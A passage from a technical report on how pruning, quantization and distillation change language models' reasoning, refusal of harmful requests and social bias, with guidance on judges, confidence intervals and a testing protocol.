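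Another option is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the response. Judges also make mistakes. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, detects 69 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 11 percent of safe ones on Meta's own test set, according to *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026). If the true share of unsafe responses is p, the judge reports

0.69 · p + 0.11 · (1 − p)

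A judge's scoring errors could make a doubling of unsafe responses from 10 to 20 percent appear as a rise from 17 to 23 percent. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared judges from two model families and found that they agreed closely on needless refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A comparison should therefore use the same judge for the original and compressed models, and preferably repeat the scoring with a second judge.

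A low attack success rate can also come from a model that refuses nearly everything. Test sets such as XSTest include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, an uncompressed Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe requests but also 51 percent of harmless ones. After pruning and one kind of repair, it refused 50 percent of unsafe requests and 6 percent of harmless ones. A paper that reported only one of these two rates would give the wrong impression of either model.

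### Measuring bias

Bias tests often use questions with no right answer except "unknown". In BBQ, a widely used set, an ambiguous question might describe two people of different ages and ask which one is forgetful, without giving any evidence. Xu and colleagues define the bias score as

s = n_reinforcing / (n_reinforcing + n_against + n_unknown)

where the numerator counts answers that follow the stereotype. An ideal model scores 0. For questions whose text does give the answer, they leave out n_unknown, so a score of 0.5 means that the model picks stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equally often.

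If compression damages a model so badly that it picks answers at random, it scores 0.333 on the ambiguous version. When the original scored 0.065, as Gemma-2-9B did for Rath and Maliakkal, random guessing looks like a fivefold increase in bias. Their Gemma model scored 0.332 after Wanda removed 70 percent of its weights, almost exactly what guessing would give. Guessing cannot explain a score well above a third, such as the 0.519 they measured for Mistral-7B at 50 percent sparsity. Accuracy on questions with a clear answer helps distinguish guessing from bias.

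### Broken text

Heavily pruned models may produce repeated words or strings of meaningless characters, and most automatic safety measures were not designed for such text. Xu and colleagues found that toxicity scores for Llama 2 13B dropped close to zero after heavy magnitude pruning, but the outputs were "not even language", so they contained no insults for the classifier to detect.

Phrase matching makes the opposite error by counting meaningless text as a successful attack, because it contains no refusal, even though it helps nobody do harm. In Chhabra and Khalili's test, magnitude pruning raised the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B Chat from 16 to 60 percent. They did not separate usable answers from broken ones, so it is unclear how much of this increase represents real danger.

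A judge model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions until it answered nearly everything with a single letter. An earlier version of Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe when they followed a harmful request. This experiment involved fine-tuning rather than compression, but a judge could make the same mistake with any incoherent output.

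The remedy is to sort responses into refusal, compliance and incoherence. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives its judge separate labels for gibberish and for gibberish that contains harmful material. The difference can be large, as in this invented example with 100 harmful requests:

| | Refusal | Compliance | Incoherence | Success rate by phrase matching |
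|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Compressed | 60 | 12 | 28 | 40% |

Phrase matching suggests that attacks succeed four times as often, but the number of usable harmful answers has risen only from 10 to 12. As a share of coherent responses, compliance has risen from 10 to 17 percent. The count measures the danger from this model as it is, while the share gives some idea of how often the model might comply if later training restored its fluency.

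### How much can 100 prompts show?

A test with 100 prompts leaves wide uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate it, and *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) notes that it remains reliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. For a measured rate p from n prompts, the 95 percent interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

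with z = 1.96.

| Attacks that succeed | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 3.7% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.2 to 5.4% |
| 16 of 100 | 10 to 24% |
| 60 of 100 | 50 to 69% |
| 160 of 1,000 | 14 to 18% |

In Chhabra and Khalili's study, the original Llama 2 model had a success rate of 16 percent, and its Wanda versions had 17 percent. With 100 prompts, this result is no evidence that the models differ, and it is not good evidence that they are equally safe.

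Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt gives a more sensitive test than comparing separate confidence intervals for each model. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which excludes prompts on which both models score the same. If b answers got worse after compression and c got better, the test calculates the probability that a fair coin tossed b + c times would land heads at least b times.

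Suppose the original answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the compressed model answers 52, with 12 correct answers lost and 4 gained. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of at least 12 losses among those 16 questions would be 3.8 percent, which is fairly good evidence of damage. Treating the two scores as independent would give about 13 percent. The paired test is more sensitive because most questions are equally easy or hard for both models, and it removes that shared variation.

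The same test shows that a small sample may not be enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with 1 of Chhabra and Khalili's 100 plain requests before pruning, and with 4 after Wanda with ordinary instruction data. Even if only three answers changed, all from refusal to compliance, a fair coin would land heads three times in a row 12.5 percent of the time.

Using more prompts makes smaller differences detectable. If compression changes 10 percent of answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.2 points with 100 prompts and 1 point with 1,000. Kübler and colleagues used more than 20,000 questions for each model and could detect a loss of 0.3 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Their test did not flag any reruns of the uncompressed models.

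### What a larger test set cannot fix

Testing a compressed model on more prompts reduces uncertainty only about that model. A claim about a method that uses calibration text requires testing several models, each compressed with a different sample of text, because results can vary even between samples from the same source. Rath and Maliakkal asked every question five times with different random seeds, but they used only one pruned model per setting, so their repetitions measure how much that model's answers vary and can't show how much the results depend on the calibration text.

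Software faults can also look like compression damage. Kübler and colleagues measured a drop from 57 to 18 percent in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. The loss was much smaller when they checked the same files in another program, and they suspect a bug in vLLM.

### A short protocol

1. State the bits per original weight, including masks and step sizes, and compare methods at equal sizes.
2. Run the original and compressed models with the same software, prompts and settings. Run the original twice to see how many answers change without compression, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does for small decision models.
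3. For methods that need calibration text, compress the model several times with different samples.
4. Test written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. Give the guessing score for each test and count flips in both directions.
5. For safety, use both harmful and harmless requests. Sort the responses into refusal, compliance and incoherence, and have someone check a sample without knowing which model wrote it.
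6. Publish the raw counts with Wilson intervals, and compare the models prompt by prompt. With only 100 prompts, treat a difference of a few points as unresolved.

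## Which capabilities survive compression, and which are lost?

Compression usually harms multiple-choice scores less than the ability to work through a difficult problem. With 4-bit weights the difference is small. After losing half its weights, a model may still do fairly well on common-sense questions but fail most of the maths problems it used to solve.

The broadest comparison of these effects is UniComp, in which von Rad and colleagues tested models compressed with seven methods on more than 40 datasets. The methods are Wanda, SparseGPT, AWQ, GPTQ, SmoothQuant and two forms of distillation, Minitron and Low-Rank Clone. UniComp does not cover magnitude pruning or LLM.int8(). The main models are the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024.

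Four scores give average retention for different abilities:

- Knowledge covers six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU.
- Multilingual ability combines MMLU questions in other languages with BBQ, the test of social bias.
- Reasoning covers GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.
- Instruction following uses IFBench, 300 prompts whose instructions a program can check.

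| Model | Method | Knowledge | Multilingual | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wanda, 50% | 83.7% | 68.2% | 40.1% | 73.0% |
| | Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1% | 51.7% | 30.7% | 43.5% |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8% | 96.5% | 87.4% | 100% |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 89.4% |
| | SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2% | 81.9% | 87.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wanda, 50% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 79.2% | 84.4% |
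| | Wanda, 2:4 | 82.8% | 63.2% | 50.5% | 71.1% |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 99.0% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 100% |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.1% | 96.1% | 99.1% | 91.1% |
| | SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 99.5% | 92.3% | 97.5% | 95.6% |

Pruning Llama to 50 percent sparsity with Wanda reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 76.8 to 19.5 percent. AWQ lowered it by only 3.5 points, but lowered accuracy on the harder MATH-500 by 8.2 points. Distillation, like pruning, reduced reasoning more than knowledge. The better of the two Minitron models retained 95 percent of Llama's knowledge score but 61 percent of its reasoning score.

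These averages include the points a model would score by guessing. Subtracting the guessing score from each of the six knowledge tests lowers Llama's retention under Wanda from 84 to about 74 percent, and on MMLU alone from 66 to 43 percent. Guessing also raises the reasoning average. After Wanda, Llama scored 23.3 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which counts as 70 percent retention even though it is slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the two maths tests, Llama retained only 25 percent of its original score. The pruned model therefore lost more of its reasoning than its knowledge, but it lost more knowledge than the 84 percent figure suggests.

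Qwen did much better with the same method and sparsity. Its GSM8K score fell from 86.7 to 75.8 percent, though its MATH-500 score still fell sharply, from 75.6 to 42.6 percent. A result from one 7- or 8-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor guide to another, but the experiment does not show why Qwen is more robust.

### Other languages and instructions

Pruning reduced Llama's ability more in most other languages than in English. With Wanda, Llama kept 84 percent of its English score on the translated MMLU questions, 81 percent of its German score and 67 percent of its Hindi score. But the losses from compression were not consistently larger in languages with little training text. With AWQ, Llama kept 99 percent of its score in those languages and 96 percent in languages with plentiful training text.

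The combined multilingual score can be misleading because half of it comes from BBQ. SmoothQuant retained 92 percent of Llama's score on the translated questions but only 72 percent on BBQ.

The instruction-following results are less certain. Llama followed the instructions in about 85 of 300 prompts before compression and 62 after Wanda. It therefore retained about 73 percent of its original score, and Von Rad and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 52 to 94 percent. With AWQ, both models matched their original scores, but the intervals extend about 25 points either side, so a moderate loss is still possible.

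### What compression saved in practice

The efficiency measurements for Llama 3.1 8B favour quantization for saving memory and 2:4 sparsity for speed:

| Version | File size | Tokens per second | Latency | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 GB | 41,498 | 955 ms | – |
| Wanda, 50% | 15.0 GB | 42,337 | 938 ms | 41 seconds |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 15.0 GB | 71,194 | 588 ms | 41 seconds |
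| AWQ, 4 bits | 5.4 GB | 38,150 | 661 ms | 16.5 minutes |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 8.5 GB | 55,109 | 717 ms | 13.5 minutes |

The sizes are in binary gigabytes, so 15.0 GB here equals the 16.1 GB calculated earlier for this model. Unstructured pruning saved no memory and almost no time. The 2:4 pattern raised throughput by about 70 percent. Its file stayed the same size, though the compact 2:4 format would have reduced it. AWQ also nearly halved the GPU memory in use, from 20.4 to 10.5 GB.

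AWQ's throughput was slightly lower than the original model's because each request had 1,024 input tokens and only 16 output tokens. The GPU therefore spent most of its time processing prompts, where 4-bit weights do not help. AWQ would have performed better in a test with long answers.

Distillation gave the fastest model, at 78,606 tokens per second, but required far more compute than the other methods. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that producing each Minitron model took 120 to 140 hours on about 256 GPUs.

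### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so compression has more chances to cause errors. Most research on compressing these models uses DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and the R1-Distill models, which are smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such models at sizes from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives their results for AWQ on the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen. AIME-120 contains 120 problems from a difficult American school competition, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

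| Test | Original | AWQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.4% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| AIME-120 | 45.0% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.5% | 35.8% | 25.4% |

Four-bit weights caused only small losses, but at 3 bits the model lost about a third of its AIME score and over a quarter of its programming score. The loss hardly showed on GSM8K, the easiest of the maths tests. Quantizing both weights and activations to 8 bits lowered scores by less than one point on average with the best method for each model.

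Smaller models lost more. AWQ at 3 bits lowered the five-test average by 16.6 points for the 1.5B model, 6.8 for the 7B, 5.3 for the 14B and 3.2 for the 32B. GPTQ did better than AWQ at 3 bits on the three smaller models, even though AWQ had the lower perplexity in Lin and colleagues' comparison. *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) repeated some of these tests on Huawei's Ascend processors. At 4 bits, the 14B model lost 1.2 points with AWQ and 0.7 with GPTQ.

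Training may matter too. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME-120 at 3 bits, while the R1-Distill model of the same size lost 10. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning produces more specialized skills that are easier to disturb, but they tested only one model trained this way.

Pruning damages these models far more than quantization does. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, fell from 65.6 to 23.3 percent. When the model was instead quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, it scored 63.4 percent.

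The size of the loss depends heavily on the test. When von Rad and colleagues pruned the same 70B model with the same method and sparsity, its GSM8K score fell only from 93.0 to 88.4 percent. The pruned model therefore kept 95 percent of its original "reasoning" score on school arithmetic and 36 percent on competition problems.

### Is knowledge really preserved?

Contrary to UniComp, Zhang and colleagues found that pruning harms a model's memory for facts more than its reasoning. They tested knowledge with MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and the models had to answer without documents. When sparsity rose from 30 to 40 percent, the 70B model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 14 to 6 percent, while its AIME score fell only from 63.3 to 56.7 percent.

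The two studies test different things. UniComp's knowledge tests let the model choose from a list, and a damaged model may still pick an answer it could no longer produce on its own. Similarly, earlier results from Jaiswal and colleagues show that multiple-choice knowledge survives pruning fairly well, but recall without options does not.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that memory for facts depends on the number of weights, which pruning reduces and quantization does not. Their results cast doubt on this. GPTQ at 3 bits keeps every weight, yet it lowered the 70B model's MuSiQue score from 13.3 to 4.7 percent, a larger drop than SparseGPT caused at 50 percent sparsity. MuSiQue is also a weak test of what compression loses, because even the original model answered so few questions correctly.

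### Program code

Results on LiveCodeBench suggest that 4-bit weights usually preserve most of a model's programming ability. The 14B and 32B R1-Distill-Qwen models each lost about two points with 4-bit AWQ. At 3 bits, the choice of method made a large difference to the 32B model, whose score fell from 54.9 percent to 51.9 with AWQ and 41.0 with GPTQ.

For pruning, much depends on whether the calibration text includes code, as the earlier results for SparseGPT showed.

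### Long documents

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models had to find facts hidden in a long text in some tasks and judge claims about whole novels in others. The researchers also tested longer written answers, such as biographies and stories.

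On average across all these tasks, 8-bit versions lost less than 1 point, AWQ lost 1.8 and GPTQ at 4 bits lost 2.7. NF4, a 4-bit format from the bitsandbytes library that needs no calibration text, lost 6.9. Losses in finding hidden facts grew with the length of the input.

Compression affects some models much more than others, which averages don't show. On one multilingual retrieval test, NF4 lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points but raised that of Qwen2.5 72B by 0.6. Scores again fell less in English than in other languages. The 4-bit methods lowered English scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points, while NF4 lowered scores in other widely used languages by 14 points.

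### Agent tasks

An agent has to choose actions, call tools and respond to the results over many steps. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared compressed models on 12 agent tasks and related skills. 4-bit quantization lowered the models' scores by 1 to 3 percent on calling tools and planning workflows, but by 10 to 15 percent in simulated environments where they had to carry out the plan.

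For workflow planning, most methods kept performance within 5 percent of the original model's, and only magnitude pruning reduced it seriously. In the simulated environments, only AWQ and Wanda kept acceptable performance. Compressed models also had more trouble writing tool calls in JSON than in ordinary text. JSON is a strict data format, so one misplaced bracket can make a call fail.

The agent results are less certain than those for maths. The simulated environments contained only 270 tasks, including 20 text-adventure games. The calibration passages were only 512 tokens long, which can weaken Wanda's results. The models were also small by current standards, mostly 7 billion parameters or fewer.

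### Larger models

Larger models generally tolerate compression better. These are GSM8K scores from UniComp, with half the weights removed by Wanda or all the quantized weights stored in 4 bits by AWQ:

| Model | Original | Wanda | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 41.3% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.0% | 12.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.5% | 57.8% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.0% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
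| Qwen3 14B | 89.3% | 79.0% | 87.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 71.0% | 46.0% | 70.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 93.0% | 85.9% | 92.3% |

The table omits Qwen3 32B, whose uncompressed version scored 71.7 percent, well below the 4B model. That suggests a fault in the test rather than an effect of size.

Because large models lose little from quantization, a large quantized model is often better than a small 16-bit one that needs the same memory. Liu and colleagues found that the 32B R1-Distill-Qwen at 3 bits scored over 16 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the 7B version at 16 bits, which takes up about as much space. The advantage may not extend to the smallest models. Dong and colleagues found that 16-bit models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters generally did better than larger quantized models that fit in the same memory.

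### Mixture-of-experts models

Results for mixture-of-experts models conflict. AWQ usually raises perplexity less than Wanda does, but in UniComp it raised the perplexity of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 6.09 to 8.70, while Wanda raised it only to 6.23. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that current quantization methods are poorly adapted to such models. This may be because each expert processes only part of the calibration text, which gives AWQ less information about that expert's activations, but Wanda has the same disadvantage.

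Much larger mixture-of-experts models have done well with other kinds of quantization. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-0324 in the formats of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. A mostly 4-bit version lost 1.35 percent of the average score, and a mostly 2-bit version lost 14.66 percent. In the 2-bit version, the score on simple programming tasks fell from 89.0 to 82.9 percent, while the score on AIME 2024 fell from 57.9 to 31.3 percent.

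Zhang and colleagues tested the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at an average of 2.51 bits per weight, with some parts stored at higher precision than others, unlike in ordinary AWQ. The compressed model scored 76.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 73.3 for the original, a difference of one problem. Mixture-of-experts models therefore do not seem inherently hard to quantize, though the result may depend on the method.

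### Do errors accumulate over long answers?

Compression may harm reasoning because small errors accumulate. Suppose it makes a model go wrong at one step in 200. A 10-step answer would contain no such error 95 percent of the time, but a 200-step answer only 37 percent.

The losses fit this to some extent, since accuracy falls more on AIME problems, which need very long answers, than on GSM8K problems. Liu and colleagues also found that quantized models gained less than the originals from longer reasoning. But harder problems differ from easy ones in more than length, so these results don't establish whether length or another difference causes the larger losses.

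Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, looked at the errors themselves. With AWQ at 3 bits, the 1.5B R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6 to 47.0 percent, and its average answer grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. They sorted the wrong answers with the help of GPT-5, after checking its judgements against human ones:

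| Wrong answers out of 500 | Original | AWQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right answer but did not commit to it | 19 | 139 |
| All other errors | 53 | 126 |
| Total | 72 | 265 |

In over 60 percent of the additional errors, the model reached a correct answer and then changed it. This suggests that the main problem was not calculation mistakes carried through to the end.

To see where the change comes from, the team gave both models the same text at every position, so that differences could not build up, and compared their probabilities for the next token. The differences were largest where the original model was uncertain. The models agreed closely on mathematical symbols and differed most on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of thought. Making 50 such words less likely reduced this kind of error by up to 58 percent with 3-bit AWQ, but doing the same to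 random words did not help.

Long answers probably reduce accuracy, mainly by giving the model more chances to depart from correct reasoning. The evidence comes from aggressively quantized models, and the detailed error counts come from one small model. At 4 bits, accuracy and answer length stayed close to those of the original model. This report has no comparable analysis of pruned models, which may fail in other ways.

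Compression can also harm performance on tasks that need only short outputs. Mekala and colleagues found larger losses when models had to retrieve a short answer from a long text than when they wrote biographies of several hundred words.

### Were the methods tuned on the wrong tests?

Von Rad and colleagues propose another explanation, that reasoning suffers because compression methods are not selected for preserving it. Researchers usually validate these methods on tests like MMLU and ARC, so the methods that become popular are the ones that preserve those scores.

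The calibration experiment described earlier gives this explanation some support, since calibrating on maths and science questions recovered part of the reasoning ability that SparseGPT had destroyed. But the experiment shows the effect of the calibration text, not of the tests that researchers used to choose a method. Sun and colleagues compared versions of Wanda's score mainly by perplexity, and the score itself doesn't involve multiple-choice questions. The explanation also can't account for why the same method harms Llama's reasoning so much more than Qwen's.

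Task difficulty explains more of the results. In *ThinkBit* (2026), a Qwen3-14B model further trained to work at very low precision kept 91 percent of its MMLU score and 93 percent of its MATH-500 score, but only 56 percent of its AIME score. MATH-500 also requires reasoning, but the original model solved nearly all of it. A model may have ability to spare on tests it finds this easy, so compression would have to do considerable damage before the score fell.

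Some parts of a model are also much more sensitive to compression than others. Zhang and colleagues rounded only the last block's up matrix in the 8B R1-Distill-Llama to 3 bits. That matrix holds 0.7 percent of the weights, but the average score on three reasoning tests fell from 65.2 to 48.9 percent. When they quantized the whole model with 3-bit AWQ, keeping the last block's feed-forward weights in 16 bits raised the average from 46.0 to 52.6 percent. Their method for finding important matrices is not fully reliable. It ranked the first block's up matrix low, yet rounding that matrix did even more harm on AIME.

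### Good capability scores do not guarantee safety

UniComp also measured safety, fairness, privacy and other aspects of reliability on 30 datasets. Von Rad and colleagues ranked 17 combinations of method and model by retained capability and by each aspect of reliability. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The rankings for truthfulness, robustness and ethics had correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 with the capability ranking, but the safety ranking had a correlation of −0.04.

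The safety score averages retention on three tests: refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, refusing plainly harmful requests, and answering harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Safety retention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 100.7% | 76.7% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98.0% | 93.1% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84.4% | 86.8% |

Wanda therefore seems to have destroyed most of Llama's mathematical ability while leaving its safety intact on average, and to have done roughly the opposite to Qwen. Llama's score for refusing plainly harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 77.9 percent, but its scores on the other two safety tests rose, which offset the drop in the average.

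The low scores for Wanda on Qwen and GPTQ on Llama come almost entirely from the jailbreak test, which is the least reliable part of the study. In a check of 13 responses, the automatic judge agreed with a person on only 8. Some figures may also be misprints, because the same values recur to two decimal places for different models and tests. For example, 77.85 is both Llama's score for refusing plainly harmful requests after Wanda and the jailbreak score of both models after AWQ.

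Even without these problems, 17 combinations are too few to show that safety and capability are unrelated. A correlation of −0.04 from a sample of this size is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. If the safety scores are sound, the result rules out a relationship as close as the one for truthfulness. Someone who has tested only a compressed model's capabilities still needs to test its refusals.

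## Does compression make models less safe or more biased?

Storing a model in 8 bits rarely changes how often it refuses harmful requests or gives stereotyped answers. The evidence on 4-bit models conflicts. Removing half the weights makes some models much more biased but barely affects others.

### Early studies of Llama 2

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared five compression methods on eight dimensions of trustworthiness, including toxicity, fairness and robustness. Models quantized to 4 bits stayed as trustworthy as the original, but models with half their weights removed did not. This suggested that quantizing a model is safer than pruning it.

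Xu and colleagues thought that a combined trustworthiness score left out too much detail, so they measured toxic text separately from stereotyped answers. They tested Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained further to follow instructions. They removed 10 to 60 percent of the weights with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and a gradient-based method, and quantized the models with LLM.int8(), GPTQ and AWQ.

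Pruning lowered toxicity scores, but only because the pruned models' text broke down. Stereotyping stayed level or rose. On BBQ questions whose text gives the answer, accuracy dropped sharply and the bias score rose as more weights were removed. Magnitude-pruned models followed a different pattern, which Xu and colleagues tentatively link to these models' steeper loss of ability.

Low toxicity does not imply low bias in uncompressed models either. Tülu 2 13B wrote almost no toxic text, but its bias score on BBQ was 8.4, compared with 7.2 for Llama 2 13B.

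The quantized models stayed close to the originals on toxicity, bias and accuracy. This is useful evidence about LLM.int8(), because many later studies use other 8-bit formats. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier safety studies of quantized models, and only this one and a 2024 study include LLM.int8(). The 2024 study found that the social biases of Qwen chat models were largely unchanged.

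Xu and colleagues also found that heavier compression increased bias against some social groups and decreased it against others, with no clear pattern. An average over all groups could therefore hide both changes.

### Stereotyped answers after pruning

Rath and Maliakkal tested newer models on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where guessing gives the stereotyped answer a third of the time. The table shows how often each model gave that answer before and after losing half its weights, averaged over five categories such as age and religion:

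| Model | Original | Random pruning | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 32.8% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 32.4% | 33.6% | 14.4% |

Random pruning reduced all three models to guessing. Wanda made Mistral far more biased. Stereotyped answers increased in all five categories, most for socioeconomic status, where they rose from 28.4 to 58.5 percent. The model's perplexity rose by only 3.5 percent, so anyone who checked only perplexity would have missed the increase in bias.

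Rath and Maliakkal's "Smart Pruning Paradox" is that the method that best preserves language ability also amplifies bias the most. At 50 percent sparsity, only Mistral fits this pattern. Wanda left the bias of Gemma and Phi almost unchanged, while magnitude pruning reduced Phi to guessing.

After Wanda pruned them to 70 percent sparsity, all three models gave many more stereotyped answers than before. Gemma was close to guessing by then, but Mistral gave stereotyped answers 40.5 percent of the time and Phi 38.1 percent, so these two retained some real bias.

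The paper also reports that, at this sparsity, pruned models gave at least one stereotyped answer in five runs to 48 to 59 percent of the questions that the original had never answered with a stereotype. Guessing could produce a similar figure. A model that guessed independently in each run would give at least one stereotyped answer to 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 percent, of the questions, and one that repeated its first guess in every run would do so for 33 percent.

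### Bias flips in quantized models

Quantization can change many individual answers without changing the overall bias score. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested ten chat models and 50 quantized versions of them on 13 bias datasets. On a set of multi-turn conversations, 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score had not changed significantly. On the BBQ dataset, the figure was 13 to 14 percent.

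Overall scores rose about as often as they fell. About 2 percent of the bias measures changed significantly with 8-bit round-to-nearest, compared with 9 percent with 4-bit GPTQ, 11 percent with AWQ and 12 percent with 4-bit round-to-nearest. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

An answer was more likely to flip if the original model had been unsure of it. Across the datasets, 10 to 20 percent of the most uncertain answers changed, while usually fewer than 2 percent of the confident ones did. Dutta and colleagues similarly linked flips in ordinary test answers to small probability margins. Hua and colleagues also trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, and more of its answers flipped. The training may have changed other things too, so this is only partial evidence that uncertainty causes flips.

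Some groups fared worse than the averages suggest. Across all the models, the share of biased BBQ answers fell by 1.1 points for questions about short people and rose by 1.6 points for questions about men. In the quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men.

The paper's abstract gives more extreme figures, −14.1 and +18.6 points. The first comes from a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 14B and the second from a round-to-nearest version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, although the paper's introduction describes such a range as occurring within the same model. Both are the largest changes among many groups and models, so chance probably inflates them.

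Rath and Maliakkal conclude that pruning is a categorically greater risk than quantization by comparing Hua and colleagues' 21 percent with their own 48 to 59 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Hua and colleagues counted switches in either direction in a single response, while Rath and Maliakkal counted questions that drew any new stereotyped answer in five attempts. Pruning may well be riskier, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

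### Why bias results are hard to compare

Researchers use different methods to determine which option a model chose. Hua and colleagues note that some take the option whose first token is most probable, while others let the model write a response and search it for an option. If the search fails, researchers may count the response as safe, count it as an error, or drop it. A compressed model that has trouble with the answer format could therefore appear more or less biased depending on these choices.

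Hua and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge open-ended text. They found that on some of their datasets, only 40 to 55 percent of the bias changes it flagged were real, so they treat the flip rates on those datasets as upper limits.

Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* reports that whether heavier compression increases bias depends on which judge scores the answers. It argues that standard tests rely on short exchanges, where quantization does the least damage, and miss the longer answers, where it does more. For example, a 1-bit model's answer to a Russian-language request included an unprompted generalization about women.

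Very low precision may increase bias more consistently. *QuantiBias* (2026) cites a finding that aggressive quantization slightly raises stereotyping in model-written text. It also cites *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), in which 3-bit models gave stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions that the original models had answered without bias.

### Safety ratings on harder questions

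Kharinaev and colleagues created OpenSafetyMini, a set of 1,067 questions, to test the safety of written answers. They chose questions that GPT-4o judged a model would probably decline to answer, then removed poor ones by hand. The table shows the share of two chat models' responses that Gemma 2 27B judged safe. QUIK leaves the most important channels unrounded.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
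|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

No 4-bit method was safest for both models. QUIK matched the original Llama's score but lowered Mistral's by more than eight points. AWQ's 3.6-point loss on Llama was larger than chance would normally produce with this many questions, but its 1.7-point loss on Mistral was not.

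The judge's ratings matched human ratings 92 percent of the time. Five linguists also rated some of the Llama versions. They found that QuIP# at 2 bits raised unsafe responses from 7.4 to 13.5 percent, and responses with errors, such as gibberish or repetition, from 0.7 to 6.3 percent.

Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a Llama model that someone had modified to stop it from refusing requests. Only 63.3 percent of its answers on OpenSafetyMini were safe. But on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, it scored 73.9 percent, the same as the original model. A multiple-choice test can therefore fail to detect that a model has stopped refusing requests.

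### Two conflicting studies from 2026

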